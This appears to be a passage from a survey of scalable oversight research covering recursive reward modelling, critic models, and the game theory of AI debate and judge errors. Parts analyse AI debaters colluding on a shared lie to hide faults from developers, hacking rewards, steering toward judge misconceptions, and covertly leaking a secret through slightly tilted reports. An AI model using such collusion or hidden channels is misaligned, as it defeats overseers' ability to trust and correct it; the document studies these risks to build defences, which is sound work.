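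Irving and colleagues suggest training the questioner adversarially by rewarding it for revealing inconsistencies in the answers. Its questions could then be better than any a person would have asked, and debate would lose the advantage it has when there are many subquestions. But amplification would depend, as debate does, on an opponent strong enough to find the flaw.

### How errors accumulate

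Leike and colleagues leave open whether one model's mistakes lead to larger mistakes in the next. They argue that if training can keep the mistakes within bounds, trust in the first model extends to the later ones the way a proof by induction extends from one number to all numbers.

A simple calculation shows how demanding this is. Suppose each question splits into b subquestions, down to depth d, and the final verdict needs every leaf to be right. If each leaf is wrong with probability ε, independently of the others, then

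P(no error) = (1 − ε)^(bᵈ).

With three-way splits, a tree of depth four has 81 leaves. If each leaf has a 1% chance of error, there is a 44% chance that all of them are correct. The last column also assumes a 1% chance of error each time someone combines three answers into one.

| Depth | Leaves | Chance that all leaves are right | Chance that all leaves and combinations are right |
|---|---|---|---|
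| 1 | 3 | 97% | 96% |
| 2 | 9 | 91% | 88% |
| 3 | 27 | 76% | 67% |
| 4 | 81 | 44% | 30% |
| 5 | 243 | 9% | 3% |

The error rate per leaf would have to fall to about one in 1,600 for a 95% chance that all 81 leaves are correct. If three evaluators judge each leaf independently and the majority decides, the error rate falls further, from 1% to 0.03%, and the chance that all 81 are correct rises from 44% to 98%. If the three are copies of one model and make the same mistakes, the chance stays at 44%.

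Correlation between errors in different leaves has the opposite effect. If the only possible error is a misunderstood definition that spoils all the leaves at once, and this happens 1% of the time, the tree is free of error 99% of the time.

Spot checks help when a false verdict requires many false leaves. Li, Xun and colleagues give the example of a claim that is true if most papers in a field support it. If a model reports that two thirds of the papers do, but the claim is false, the model must have misreported at least a quarter of the papers it called favourable, so ten random checks of those papers have about a 94% chance of finding a misreported one. But if it reports that 50 papers out of 99 are favourable, one misreported paper is enough to reverse the verdict, and each check has only a 2% chance of finding it.

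These sums treat errors as accidents, whereas a model in training can learn to seek out the cases that its evaluators get wrong.

Christiano and colleagues saw errors accumulate mildly. One of their five toy tasks was to apply a reshuffling of up to 64 items many times, which a program split into two runs of half the length. At each depth, the team of program and model was slightly less accurate than the model was one level down, because the team needed several correct answers from the model. The model was less accurate still because it was imitating the team. Training still solved all five tasks, almost as fast as training on the correct answers did. It needed between 6,000 and 24,000 demonstrations of how to split a question, whereas ordinary supervised learning needed tens of millions of solved examples. But a program did the splitting, so the experiment gives no evidence that people can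 split up real problems.

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) calculate how likely a chain of overseers is to succeed. In nested scalable oversight, a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of the next. Every step has to succeed, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each step. Adding steps narrows the ability gap at each step but creates more opportunities to fail.

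Ability is measured in Elo points, the chess rating scale, on which a 400-point lead means winning ten games out of eleven. If extra ability benefits both sides equally and the overseer has no built-in advantage, overseeing a system 400 points stronger succeeds 9% of the time in one step and 6% in two. If the rules give the overseer a 600-point advantage across the same gap, the chance is 76% in one step, 83% in two and 82% in three. In this model, extra steps help only when the task already favours the overseer.

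Engels and colleagues then estimated the advantage from games between language models. For a 400-point gap and the best number of steps, they put the chance of success at 51.7% for debate, 13.5% for the party game Mafia, 10.0% for spotting hidden malicious code and 9.4% for a simulated escape by an AI. Debate's figure is higher mostly because a judge who tosses a coin is right half the time. More encouragingly, on one set of questions, more capable judges did better while more capable debaters were no better at misleading them. On another set, neither side's ability made much difference. The experiments covered only single steps, and the figures for longer chains assume that one step's failure does not affect the next.

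### One layer of help

The most direct evidence that helpers improve evaluation comes from experiments with a single layer. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained models to criticise summaries by imitating human-written critiques. People who saw the models' critiques found about 50% more flaws than people without them. When the summaries were deliberately misleading, people with help found the planted flaw 50% more often.

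Saunders and colleagues also compared models' ability to detect that an answer is flawed with their ability to describe the flaw. They found no clear sign that the second ability catches up as models grow, and concluded that even large models may detect flaws that they do not describe. The models were trained by imitation, so they were not necessarily concealing these flaws. But an evaluator who relies on such a helper can still miss a flaw that the helper could have detected.

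In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues found a way to penalise such omissions. They paid programmers to insert subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and to describe each one. The programmers then ranked several critiques of the altered code, and the researchers used those rankings to train a reward model for a critic called CriticGPT. Because the programmers knew about at least one serious bug, they could tell when a critique missed it.

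CriticGPT caught more of the inserted bugs than human reviewers, who spent a median of 50 minutes on each piece of code. On code with naturally occurring errors, people preferred model-written critiques to human ones 63% of the time. The critic also reported bugs that did not exist, but people working with it reported fewer of these and caught about as many real bugs as it did alone. Training on inserted bugs teaches a critic to find only the kinds of flaw that a person can invent.

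Both experiments cover only the first step of the recursion, in which people train a helper and use it in evaluation. They measure the quality of that evaluation but do not build a chain of increasingly capable models.

### Several layers

An earlier experiment did carry the recursion further. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) trained versions of GPT-3 to summarise whole books. The model summarised short passages, then groups of those summaries, and so on to depth three. People judging a higher-level summary read only the summaries below it, so they could train the model without reading the books, which would have made each judgement more than 50 times as expensive. Wu and colleagues regard this as a form of recursive reward modelling, since the model's work at one level helps people evaluate the next. It is a simple form, because a fixed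 program split up the text and every task was a summary.

In the final test, people read 40 new books and rated the summaries. The best model scored six out of seven on just over 5% of its summaries, but on average it did much worse than human writers. Summaries of whole books scored lower than the work at any single level, which Wu and colleagues attribute to accumulated errors. The recursion worked as a way of producing summaries, but training on the whole tree was not measurably better than training on only its first branch, one group of passages and their combined summary.

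Some failures came from splitting the book into passages. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for the heroine's hand for a dance. The model saw only that passage and mistook the request for a marriage proposal. Wu and colleagues also point out that the method can miss themes that build up through details too small for any chapter summary to include.

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, tested whether each further level of criticism is easier than the one before. One group answered exam questions. Others compared two of the answers and gave their own, others compared two of those critiques, and so on. A critic could reject both sides, unlike a debate judge who must pick a winner. In mathematics, accuracy rose from 66% for the original answers to 83%, 91% and 94% at the three levels of criticism. Much of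 the gain came from putting more work into each question. A majority vote among three second-level critiques, which takes about the same effort as one third-level critique, reached 91%. The gap between that and 94% is fewer than two of the 64 questions.

The results were less regular when people judged critiques by AI models that were better at the task than the people were. People's answers at the first two levels were usually more accurate than the AI outputs they had read, but in three of the four set-ups the third level was less accurate than the second. Models judging models did worse still. Qwen2.5-14B mostly endorsed whatever the two answers it was comparing agreed on. It gave the right answer 98.4% of the time when both were right, but only 1.1% of the time when both were wrong. This experiment used recursion in evaluation but did not train the critics on the results.

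*DeepSeekMath-V2* comes closer to the full procedure. In that work, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a verifier to find the faults in a mathematical proof and give it a score of 0, 0.5 or 1. They rewarded the verifier for matching an expert's score. This left a loophole, because a verifier that gave a flawed proof the right score earned the full reward even if the faults it described were imaginary. They therefore had experts rate the verifier's analyses and used the ratings to train a meta-verifier, which checks whether the reported faults exist and justify the score. The verifier's reward became a product:

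reward = correct format × closeness to the expert's score × quality of the analysis.

The verifier now gets little or no reward when it gives the right score for an imaginary reason. The average quality of its analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and its scores were no less accurate. The meta-verifier measured that quality, so part of the rise may reflect the meta-verifier's biases. The improved verifier then served as the reward model for a third model, which wrote proofs.

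As the proofs became harder to check, Shao and colleagues first showed human experts several of the verifier's analyses for each proof, which is the kind of help Leike and colleagues had in mind. In the last two rounds of training, they stopped using the experts. The verifier examined each proof many times, and the meta-verifier voted on every fault it reported. If enough analyses with the lowest score survived the votes, the proof got that score, and if no reported fault survived, the proof counted as correct. The votes protect against imaginary faults but not against a real fault that every analysis misses, so the method depends on the verifier not missing the same fault every time.

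Human mathematicians marked the finished model's best proofs, an independent check on all three layers. The model scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, where the best human score was 90. This is good evidence that layered rewards can work in a field where experts can still recognise a correct result.

Research in 2026 has extended the idea to subjects without exact proofs. A reward model that chooses between two answers is often right by luck, so rewarding only its choice can reinforce poor reasoning. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes a reward for critiques that resemble human ones. The measure of resemblance was accurate only 85.71% of the time, and its errors made training unstable and weakened the reward model it helped train.

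Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, replaced overall resemblance with a checklist. A second model, the MetaCritic, lists the points that a good critique should cover and marks each as matched, missing or incorrect. The critique's score is

2 × matched / (2 × matched + missing + 2 × incorrect),

so a critique with six points matched, three missing and one incorrect scores about 0.71. The MetaCritic learned from 12,000 examples with human critiques, and training then extended its use to 48,000 examples for which people had recorded only a preference. The resulting reward models beat those from earlier training methods on seven benchmarks. The checklist gives critics a reason to mention important flaws, but it derives from what human critics noticed. It adds one layer of checking above the reward model and does not go on to train a series of more capable helpers.

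Two other methods each implement a different part of the recursion. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026), a weaker model criticises a stronger one, and the stronger model learns to do as well without the criticism as with it. This is close to a single step of amplification, and repeating it brought further improvement. In *Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents* (2026), a model assigns subtasks to copies of itself, which can split them again, and also writes the criteria for scoring the results. The depth of recursion varies, and each level has a learned evaluator. But the training compares those criteria with verified outcomes, so it still needs tasks whose results someone can check.

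## Opposed payoffs and when they favour honesty

A helper in recursive reward modelling may lose nothing by staying silent about a serious error, whereas a debater gains by exposing its opponent's errors. Debate is a zero-sum game, in which one player's gain is exactly the other's loss, so neither debater gains if both agree on a falsehood.

A designer can also give one debater a payoff of r, the probability that the judge assigns to its side, and the other a payoff of 1 − r. These payoffs add up to one, but subtracting one half from each gives r − ½ and ½ − r, which add up to zero. Subtracting the same amount from all of a player's payoffs doesn't change which strategies that player prefers, so the two games have the same equilibria.

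### Why a shared reward invites a shared lie

Suppose a judge asks two debaters whether a drug lowers blood pressure, and the true answer is no. Each debater either tells the truth or tells the same plausible lie. The judge cannot tell which answer is true, only whether the debaters agree, so it gives each of them a payoff of 1 if they agree and 0 if they don't. The first debater's payoff comes first in each cell.

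| Shared reward | Second tells the truth | Second lies |
|---|---|---|
| First tells the truth | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| First lies | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

If both debaters lie, either one loses its reward by switching to the truth alone, so lying together is a Nash equilibrium. Telling the truth together is also an equilibrium, but the payoffs do not favour it over lying. Kovařík and Carey describe the incentive as "I won't tell on you if you don't tell on me", and note that it can also arise when both debaters lose reward after an inconclusive debate. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) treats two provers as effectively one player if they have the same training objective and can coordinate.

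Now suppose the payoffs are opposed, and the judge sides with a truth-teller against a liar 90% of the time.

| Opposed rewards | Second tells the truth | Second lies |
|---|---|---|
| First tells the truth | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.9, 0.1 |
| First lies | 0.1, 0.9 | 0.5, 0.5 |

A debater that switches from the shared lie to the truth now raises its payoff from 0.5 to 0.9, and the only equilibrium is for both to tell the truth. But if the judge sided with the truth-teller only 40% of the time, each debater would do better by lying, whatever the other did. Opposed payoffs reward a debater for exposing an error only if the judge recognises that it has done so.

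Making models oppose each other can also lower the judge's accuracy when the models are already trying to be accurate. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* describes a method in which two models with conflicting answers look for the premise or step on which they disagree, and either may adopt the other's answer. Judges reached 62.1% accuracy with this method, against 49.2% with debates in which both models had to keep defending their initial answers. However, both models may settle on the wrong answer, which the paper calls an agreement trap. The paper's theory assumes that the judge almost always accepts an agreed answer, so the judge would rarely catch this error. It also assumes that the models generally follow instructions and reason reliably. The result supports letting honest models change their minds, but it does not show that they would stay honest if training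 rewarded them for agreeing.

### Kovařík and Carey's model of truth-telling

Kovařík and Carey ask when opposed payoffs lead to true answers. Their general debate game has a set of possible worlds, a question, a set of allowed answers and a measure of how far each answer is from the truth. The debaters see which world is real, choose answers simultaneously and then take turns arguing. The judge may make one check of its own before awarding the payoffs. A debate is truth-promoting if every equilibrium leads to a correct answer, and ε-truth-promoting if the error in every equilibrium is at most ε.

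They derive most of their results for feature debate, their generalisation of the digit game, with facts in place of pixels. The answers are numbers between 0 and 1, such as the probability that a claim is true. If the debaters answer a₁ and a₂ and the judge's final estimate is f, the first debater receives

|f − a₂| − |f − a₁|,

and the second receives the negative of this. With answers of 0.7 and 0.3 and a final estimate of 0.6, the first debater gets 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 and the second gets −0.2.

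One debater therefore tries to raise the estimate and the other to lower it. If both play optimally, the estimate ends at one value when the debater lowering it speaks last, and at an equal or higher value when the other does. Kovařík and Carey prove that, when a random draw decides who speaks first, the optimal answers are exactly those between these two values. The largest error among these answers is at least half the gap between the two values. Developers can test a debate by reversing the order of speakers. If this changes the payoffs much, the debate is probably not tracking the truth.

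Debates that are too short to reveal every relevant fact can fail in several ways, one of which is that some questions favour one side. Suppose a contract is valid only if it meets ten legal requirements, and the judge initially gives each requirement an independent 50% chance of being met. The contract meets all ten, but each debater has only five turns. The honest debater can show that five requirements are met, while its opponent only has to spend its turns on irrelevant facts. The judge then gives the contract a 1/32 chance, or about 3%, of being valid.

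Other questions make the debate unstable. One example is the question of whether an odd number of switches are on. If each switch is equally likely to be on or off, the judge's estimate stays at 50% until the debaters have revealed every switch. If the judge instead expects nearly all the switches to be off, each switch that turns out to be on moves the judge from near-certainty in one answer to near-certainty in the other, which gives the last speaker a large advantage.

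A dishonest debater can also waste time with distracting evidence. It reveals an unlikely problem that would make its opponent's answer wrong, and the opponent has to use a turn to reveal an equally unlikely fact that cancels the problem, leaving the true answer unchanged. In a worse version, each distraction takes several turns to explain away, and the judge runs out of patience before the opponent can finish.

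Kovařík and Carey also find two kinds of question for which even short debates can come close to the truth. In one, the facts are independent evidence about a hidden yes-or-no answer, so each fact multiplies the odds by a fixed amount. Both debaters then do best by revealing their strongest evidence. Suppose the odds start even, three facts in favour multiply them by 8, 4 and 2, and two facts against divide them by 4 and 2.

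| Turns per debater | Odds after best play | Judge's probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 to 1 | 67% |
| 2 | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| 3 | 8 to 1 | 89%, the correct value |

The order of speakers makes no difference here, and the error depends on how unequal the two sides' unused evidence is. If the debaters present their strongest evidence first, the judge can stop early, once the losing side could not change the result even if all its remaining evidence were as strong as its last piece.

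In the other favourable kind, the facts steadily decrease in importance, and each argument reveals one more binary digit of a fact. Let L be a limit on how quickly the answer can change as the weighted facts change. If the first fact has weight 1/2, the second 1/4 and so on, the error after N rounds is at most L/2^k, where k is √N rounded down. For L = 1, this bound is 1/16 after 16 rounds and about 1/1,000 after 100.

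These guarantees depend on an unusually good judge. It starts with the correct probabilities and updates them correctly on each fact, although it ignores the possibility that debaters chose the facts strategically. Debaters in the model cannot lie about a fact, because Kovařík and Carey assume the opponent would point out the lie and the judge would check. The model also leaves out general claims (such as the totals in the prime-counting debate), which Kovařík and Carey consider critical to the success of debate.

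### Order, risk and choice of side

A debate can be unfair even when the debaters' payoffs are opposed. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025), Carro, Mester and colleagues had four language models debate 145 moral and opinion questions, with a weaker model as judge. When the debaters took turns, the judge significantly favoured the second speaker in five of the six pairings.

The remedies that Irving and colleagues suggest have drawbacks. Simultaneous statements may make the game noisier or harder to learn, and a second debate in the opposite order doubles the judge's reading. If judges gave graded scores, they could also add a fixed bonus for the disadvantaged side, as Go does by giving the second player 6.5 extra points, but it is unclear how people should produce such scores.

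A graded score would also discourage a losing debater from making reckless arguments. Suppose scores range from −1 to 1, any positive score wins, and a debater expects −0.4 if it continues honestly. A misleading claim has a 20% chance of raising its score to 0.5 and an 80% chance of lowering it to −0.9 when the opponent exposes the claim. If only winning counts, the claim raises the debater's chance of winning from zero to 20%. If the score itself is the reward, the claim lowers the expected payoff from −0.4 to −0.62. Irving and colleagues note that some risk-taking is useful, since a losing debater may search for a subtle argument that proves important.

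Debaters in the original game choose their own answers, but experimenters usually assign the sides so that each question has one honest and one dishonest debater. Assigning sides ensures that someone challenges every answer, but it also rewards one debater for deceiving the judge. If debaters choose freely, two copies of a model may make the same mistake and have nothing to debate. A compromise is to let a proposer choose its answer and always have a critic look for flaws in it. Irving and colleagues also suggest telling the judge to punish misleading statements once the opponent exposes them, even if the question remains unanswered.

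Letting models choose which side to argue does not ensure sincerity either. When Carro and colleagues described a judge whose views conflicted with a model's own, the model often chose to argue for the judge's presumed view. Without such a description, models rarely argued against their own views. They were still more persuasive when they argued for their own views, which is some evidence that sincerity helps. However, the questions had no correct answers, so Carro and colleagues could not test whether the verdicts were correct.

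### Dominant, Nash and Stackelberg guarantees

Theorems about debate make promises of different strengths about honest play.

| Guarantee | Promise | What training has to achieve |
|---|---|---|
| Dominant strategy | One honest way of playing does best whatever the opponent does | Each side finds its honest strategy |
| Honesty in every Nash equilibrium | The answer is honest whenever neither side can gain by changing strategy alone | Both sides settle into an equilibrium |
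| Stackelberg | Once the proposer has committed to a strategy, the critic has a reply that defeats it if it is dishonest | The critic keeps finding that reply as the proposer changes |

Suppose a proposer hides an error in one of a report's ten chapters. A critic with time to check all ten will find the error wherever it is, so checking them all is a dominant strategy. A critic with time to check only one can still find the error if the proposer follows a fixed rule, such as hiding errors in the longest chapter, and the critic knows that rule. If the proposer switches to the shortest chapter, the critic will miss the error until it learns a new strategy.

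For completeness and soundness, *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* requires the strongest kind of guarantee, because it fixes each side's honest strategy in advance and allows the opponent unlimited computing time. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* gives a Stackelberg guarantee for a different protocol. Its honest critic builds replies by repeatedly running the proposer against itself, which is possible only once the proposer's strategy is fixed. The guarantee against wrong answers is also an average over questions, so the judge may still accept the proposer's false answers on a few of them.

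Li and colleagues later obtained a dominant-strategy guarantee for the same class of problems. They argue that dominant strategies are much easier to train for and make training more stable. A debater learning a dominant strategy can keep the same target while its opponent changes. Under a Stackelberg guarantee, training has to keep the critic close to its best reply, or the proposer may be rewarded for a lie that a better-trained critic would have defeated. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* does provide a warning sign, which is that the proposer's average payoff against a suitably trained critic falls below a known threshold if the proposer cannot make arguments of the required kind.

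A Nash guarantee does not apply to play before training settles, and it must hold at every equilibrium. The shared-reward game above has an honest equilibrium and a dishonest one, and training could end in either.

### Common interests outside the game

All these guarantees assume that the debaters care only about the payoffs the designer gives them. Irving and colleagues point out that playing a zero-sum game repeatedly does not change the best play. A debater has no reason to go easy on its opponent in one debate in return for a favour in a later one, because any gain for one debater is a loss for the other.

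That reasoning fails if the debaters share an interest. Suppose two copies of a model both gain from hiding a fault from their developers. In the game with opposed rewards, exposing the shared lie raises a debater's payoff by 0.4. If hiding the fault is worth more than 0.4 to each copy, the shared lie is an equilibrium again, even though the official payoffs still add up to one. A capable debater could also create a shared interest by hacking the system so that both sides always win. Irving and colleagues reply that its opponent could win by reporting the attempt, but this works only if the opponent prefers one honest victory to a permanent reward.

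Irving and colleagues favour using the same weights for both debaters because this matches their abilities, but copies are also likely to overlook the same errors. They suggest letting each debater read the other's internal activations from earlier turns, which would make a deliberate lie trivial to discover, though not necessarily to refute. Training would have to treat those activations as fixed inputs, so that a debater does not learn to shape its own activations to manipulate its opponent.

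In *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026) study how to reward AI agents whose preferences and abilities are both unknown to the designer, assuming that an agent can hide an ability but cannot fake one. Their stylised examples include linking several agents' rewards so that the agents compete, and scoring agents against their peers.

### Honest statements that serve another goal

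A debater may also pursue a goal of its own without lying or losing. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, give the example of a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe. A debater can prove that it is unsafe with evidence that also hints at neglected maintenance, a matter the judge never asked about. Their model gives the debater the combined objective

U = Φ + λΨ,

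where Φ measures success at the official task, such as winning, Ψ measures success at the hidden goal, and λ is the weight of the hidden goal. The debater maximises U while keeping its expected task performance above a required level.

In a doubly-efficient debate about a computation with random steps, the debater reports the probability that the next bit is 1 at every step. A random number that both sides help generate then determines the bit. If the opponent challenges a report, the verifier samples that step repeatedly and rules against the debater if the report is off by at least 1/(4d). Here d is about 150 times K, a measure of how strongly small errors in the steps can affect the final result.

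The debater in their example knows a secret with two possible values. It raises every report by a small amount Δ for one value and lowers every report by Δ for the other. No single report is far enough off to lose a challenge, but over many steps the transcript contains slightly too many ones or zeros, which reveals the secret.

Holland and colleagues prove that if the tilt Δ is below 1/(16d) and both sides take enough samples, the debater's chance of winning stays within about 1.4 percentage points of the computation's true probability of answering "yes". The amount of information disclosed grows at least in proportion to Δ²T, where T is the number of steps, until it reaches a fixed share of the initial uncertainty about the secret.

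This particular channel seems slow. For K = 1, d is 150 and the theorem on winning covers tilts below 1/2,400, so Δ²T reaches 1 only after more than 5.7 million steps. A debater arguing in ordinary language has more freedom because it can choose which true facts to mention, but the theorem does not measure how much it could convey that way. The disclosure theorem also assumes that no step is nearly certain and that the secret is uncertain at the start. It measures the information in the transcript but does not measure whether the judge notices that information or forms a mistaken belief.

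Holland and colleagues propose letting the opponent also challenge the average error over the last W steps. With enough samples, a debater that reports accurately about a true claim still wins at least 60% of the time, while one that tilts every report by 1/(d√W) or more wins at most 1 time in 150. The verifier has to examine W steps instead of one. Holland and colleagues present this as a defence only against the strategy they studied, not against disclosure in general. If a debater alternated between raising and lowering its reports in a prearranged pattern, its average error would be near zero, but a reader who knew the pattern could still recover the secret.

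## How errors in the final judgement reach the answer

Debaters with opposed payoffs each have an incentive to argue for whatever the judge rewards, even when the judge is wrong to reward it. The harm from a wrong score at a leaf of the game tree depends on whether a dishonest debater can steer the debate to that leaf and whether the honest debater can prevent this.

### Errors that a liar can seek out

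Suppose a judge gives the wrong verdict at 1% of all possible endings, scattered at random. If debates ended at random, the judge would be wrong 1% of the time. But if a liar can steer the debate to any of 100 endings, the chance that at least one of them favours the lie is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

Irving and colleagues found a similar contrast in the handwritten-digit experiment. The judge's mistakes on random pixels were spread fairly widely across the digits, but the liars' successes clustered on 8 and 9.

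The honest debater's replies can block most of these endings. Suppose each of the liar's 100 moves allows two replies, and both refute the lie if the judge scores them correctly. The liar then needs a move after which the judge would score both endings wrongly. The chance of this is 1 in 10,000 for any one move and about 1% across all 100. With three replies to each move, the chance across all 100 falls to about 1 in 10,000.

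This protection depends on the errors being scattered. Suppose each of the 100 moves allows 100 replies, which makes 10,000 endings, and the judge gets 100 of them wrong, an error rate of 1%. If the errors are scattered, the honest debater almost certainly has a good reply to every move. If all 100 errors follow the same move, perhaps because it appeals to a myth the judge believes, the liar can win every time by making that move.

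Irving and colleagues suggest keeping statements short, so that manipulating the judge takes several statements and the opponent has time to object. But *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) points out that the judge still has to recognise the flaw the opponent exposes. If the judge dismisses every objection to a certain kind of claim, every reply to such a claim leads to a wrong score.

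### When searching deeper makes play worse

Designers of game-playing programs met a related problem decades earlier. A chess program usually cannot search to the end of the game, so it looks some number of moves ahead, estimates how good each position is, and works backwards as if the estimates were exact. Nau (1980) proved in *Pathology on Game Trees* that on infinitely many game trees, looking further ahead makes the program's choices more random, unless the search reaches the end of the game. Beal and Pearl studied this effect, known as minimax pathology, in other artificial games.

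In Nau's trees, every position where the choice matters has m moves that keep the player's advantage and n that lose it. The evaluator's errors are independent and equally likely everywhere. As the search deepens, the errors spread until all the available moves tend to get the same score. The probability of a correct choice therefore approaches m/(m + n), the same as for a random move.

The table gives the results for the simplest case, with one good move and one bad one. The evaluator marks each position as won or lost and is right 90% of the time. If the scores are equal, the program tosses a coin.

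| Moves searched ahead | Chance of choosing the good move |
|---|---|
| 1 | 90% |
| 2 | 86% |
| 4 | 77% |
| 6 | 67% |
| 8 | 59% |

Chess programs nevertheless play better when they search deeper. *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2022) summarises later work by Nau and others, who found that pathology is strongest when each position offers many moves, neighbouring positions differ greatly in value, and the evaluator uses only a few distinct scores. Neighbouring chess positions tend to be similar in strength. According to *An Explanation of and Cure for Minimax Pathology*, the effect also disappears when the game has a high enough chance of ending at each position. Deeper search also helps if the evaluator is more accurate at greater depth, but the improvement may have to be large. For one class of games, Pearl calculated that the error had to fall by more than half with each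 extra level. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) says that minimax tends to amplify errors in the estimates but that pathology is uncommon in practice.

A debate with a limit on statements resembles a depth-limited search in which the judge is the evaluator. Extra turns can therefore make the verdict worse unless they lead to something the judge can assess more accurately. They do so in an example from Irving and colleagues, a debate about a proof thousands of pages long. One debater names the first faulty lemma, and the dispute narrows to a single inference that the judge can check without understanding all its terms. Debates that end in a quotation or a sum also have the kind of definite ending that keeps extra turns from making the verdict worse.

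Other features of debate are less favourable. Each turn allows an enormous number of possible statements, and the judge can only score the debate as a win or a loss. A chess program can search again after every move played and correct an earlier misjudgement, but the judge's verdict is final and becomes the reward.

Similarity between neighbouring positions can both help and harm debate. Two transcripts that differ only in the last statement usually deserve similar scores, which reduces pathology. But a judge who misunderstands a concept may make the same mistake in every transcript that relies on it, in which case the honest debater cannot avoid the error.

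### Noise, shared misconceptions and juries

Several judges can correct one another's random errors. If five judges are each right 80% of the time and err independently, the majority is right about 94% of the time. By Condorcet's jury theorem, the majority's accuracy approaches 100% as more such judges join. But if each judge is more likely to be wrong than right, adding judges makes the majority more likely to be wrong.

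Suppose instead that judges share a misconception that affects a fifth of all questions. They are right 40% of the time on those questions and 90% of the time on the rest, so their average accuracy is still 80%. Apart from the misconception, their errors are independent.

| Judges | No shared misconception | Shared misconception, random question | Shared misconception, question chosen by a liar |
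|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% | 40% |
| 5 | 94% | 86% | 32% |
| 25 | Over 99.9% | 83% | 15% |

A test on random questions would show that five judges are better than one, but a liar who knew about the misconception would find five easier to fool than one. A more diverse jury helps. If only two of the five judges hold the misconception and the others are right 80% of the time, the majority is right 77% of the time even on the question the liar chooses.

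*SLMJury* (2026), a study of small language models as judges, gives a formula for the effect of correlated errors. If each of K judges errs with probability ε, and ρ is the average correlation between two judges' errors, the variance of the share of wrong votes is

ε(1 − ε)[1 + (K − 1)ρ] / K.

With a correlation of 0.5, a hundred judges reduce this variance no more than two independent judges would. The best three-model jury in the study was only 0.06 percentage points more accurate than the best single model.

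Voudouris, Witte and Akata (2026) apply this reasoning to debate in *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols*. As Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) summarise the argument in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win, and a diverse jury may reduce this risk, but a majority vote preserves any bias that most jurors share. Voudouris, Witte and Akata therefore want juries to withstand the worst claims debaters could steer towards, not just to be accurate on average. They leave open how to weigh jurors' confidence, how to make juries diverse, whether jurors should deliberate, and whether to combine people with AI models.

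### Planning for errors in unknown places

Asking the same judge again can average out noise, but a judge with a misconception will keep making the same mistake. The debate must then reach the answer through different questions. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (Irving, 2025) suggests a way to require this. The method assumes that the judge is wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions, but not that anybody knows which ones.

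The critic chooses a set of at most a fraction ε of the questions. Whenever the judge answers one of them, the critic may replace that answer with any other. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, the proposer can win exactly when it has an argument that survives errors on any set of that size.

Suppose there are 10,000 equally likely questions and ε is 1%, so the critic can rewrite 100 answers. If the proposer's case rests on one measurement, the critic rewrites the judge's answer about that measurement and wins. If any one of 150 separate questions would establish the claim, at least 50 answers remain unchanged and the proposer wins. The rule improves soundness but reduces completeness, since a true claim that only a few questions could establish now loses.

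A comment on Irving's post describes an extreme case, a debate about whether a particular program halts. The questions relevant to that program are a tiny fraction of all questions about programs, so the critic could rewrite the answers to all of them.

The fraction ε also depends on how often each question comes up. A judge may be right about 99% of the questions people normally face, but trained debaters may steer towards strange questions, nearly all from the other 1%. Developers can see which questions trained debaters reach, but they still have to assume that the judge answers most of those correctly.

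The critic's set of questions would be far too large to write down. Irving proposes freezing a copy of the critic before the debate and asking the copy, one question at a time, whether it rejects the judge's answer. Developers can sample questions to check that the copy does not reject too many answers. But the copy would need to have worked out much of the debate in advance.

The researcher Wei Dai asked how anyone could set ε without correct answers to check the judge's against. Irving replied that larger teams with more expertise and time could sometimes supply better answers. Alternatively, developers could raise ε until debate stops making progress on the intended work, then lower it a little. This would show roughly how much protection they can have while debate still makes progress, but not whether that is enough.

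### Bounds for a person who makes mistakes

Zhang and colleagues derive guarantees that allow for a person who sometimes carries out a check wrongly. In their setup, one language model defends a claim and the person checks selected details, as in the conference-schedule example. No opponent looks for flaws, so the checks must have a known chance of exposing one, which choosing the details at random can provide.

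Two rates determine the protection in each round. The first, q, is the highest probability that a false claim passes a check the person carries out correctly. The second, c, is the lowest probability that the person carries out the check correctly. In the worst case, a false claim passes whenever the person makes a mistake, so its chance of passing is at most

r = 1 − c(1 − q).

The person keeps an evidence score that starts at 1. Each passed check multiplies the score by 1/r, and a failed check ends the review with a rejection. The person accepts the claim when the score reaches 1/δ, where δ is the tolerated risk of accepting a false claim. The average score for a false claim never rises above 1, however the model adapts its answers, so a false claim reaches a threshold of 20, for example, at most one time in 20.

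Suppose a correctly performed check catches a false claim half the time, and the person performs 99% of checks correctly. Then r is 0.505, and five passes raise the score to about 30, which is enough for a δ of 5%. A true claim has to pass all five rounds. If the model also gives an adequate answer 99% of the time, the claim passes them all with probability at least (0.99 × 0.99)⁵, or about 90%.

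Several easy checks can be safer than one complete but difficult check. Zhang and colleagues compare two ways of checking a matrix multiplication that take the same total effort. Repeating the whole calculation correctly would expose any error, but they assume a person does this only 93.8% of the time, so the upper bound on the chance of accepting a false result is 6.2%. Five simpler random tests reduce this bound to 3.3%. The advantage depends on how demanding each task is. If the full calculation were half as demanding as they assume, its bound would be 3.4%.

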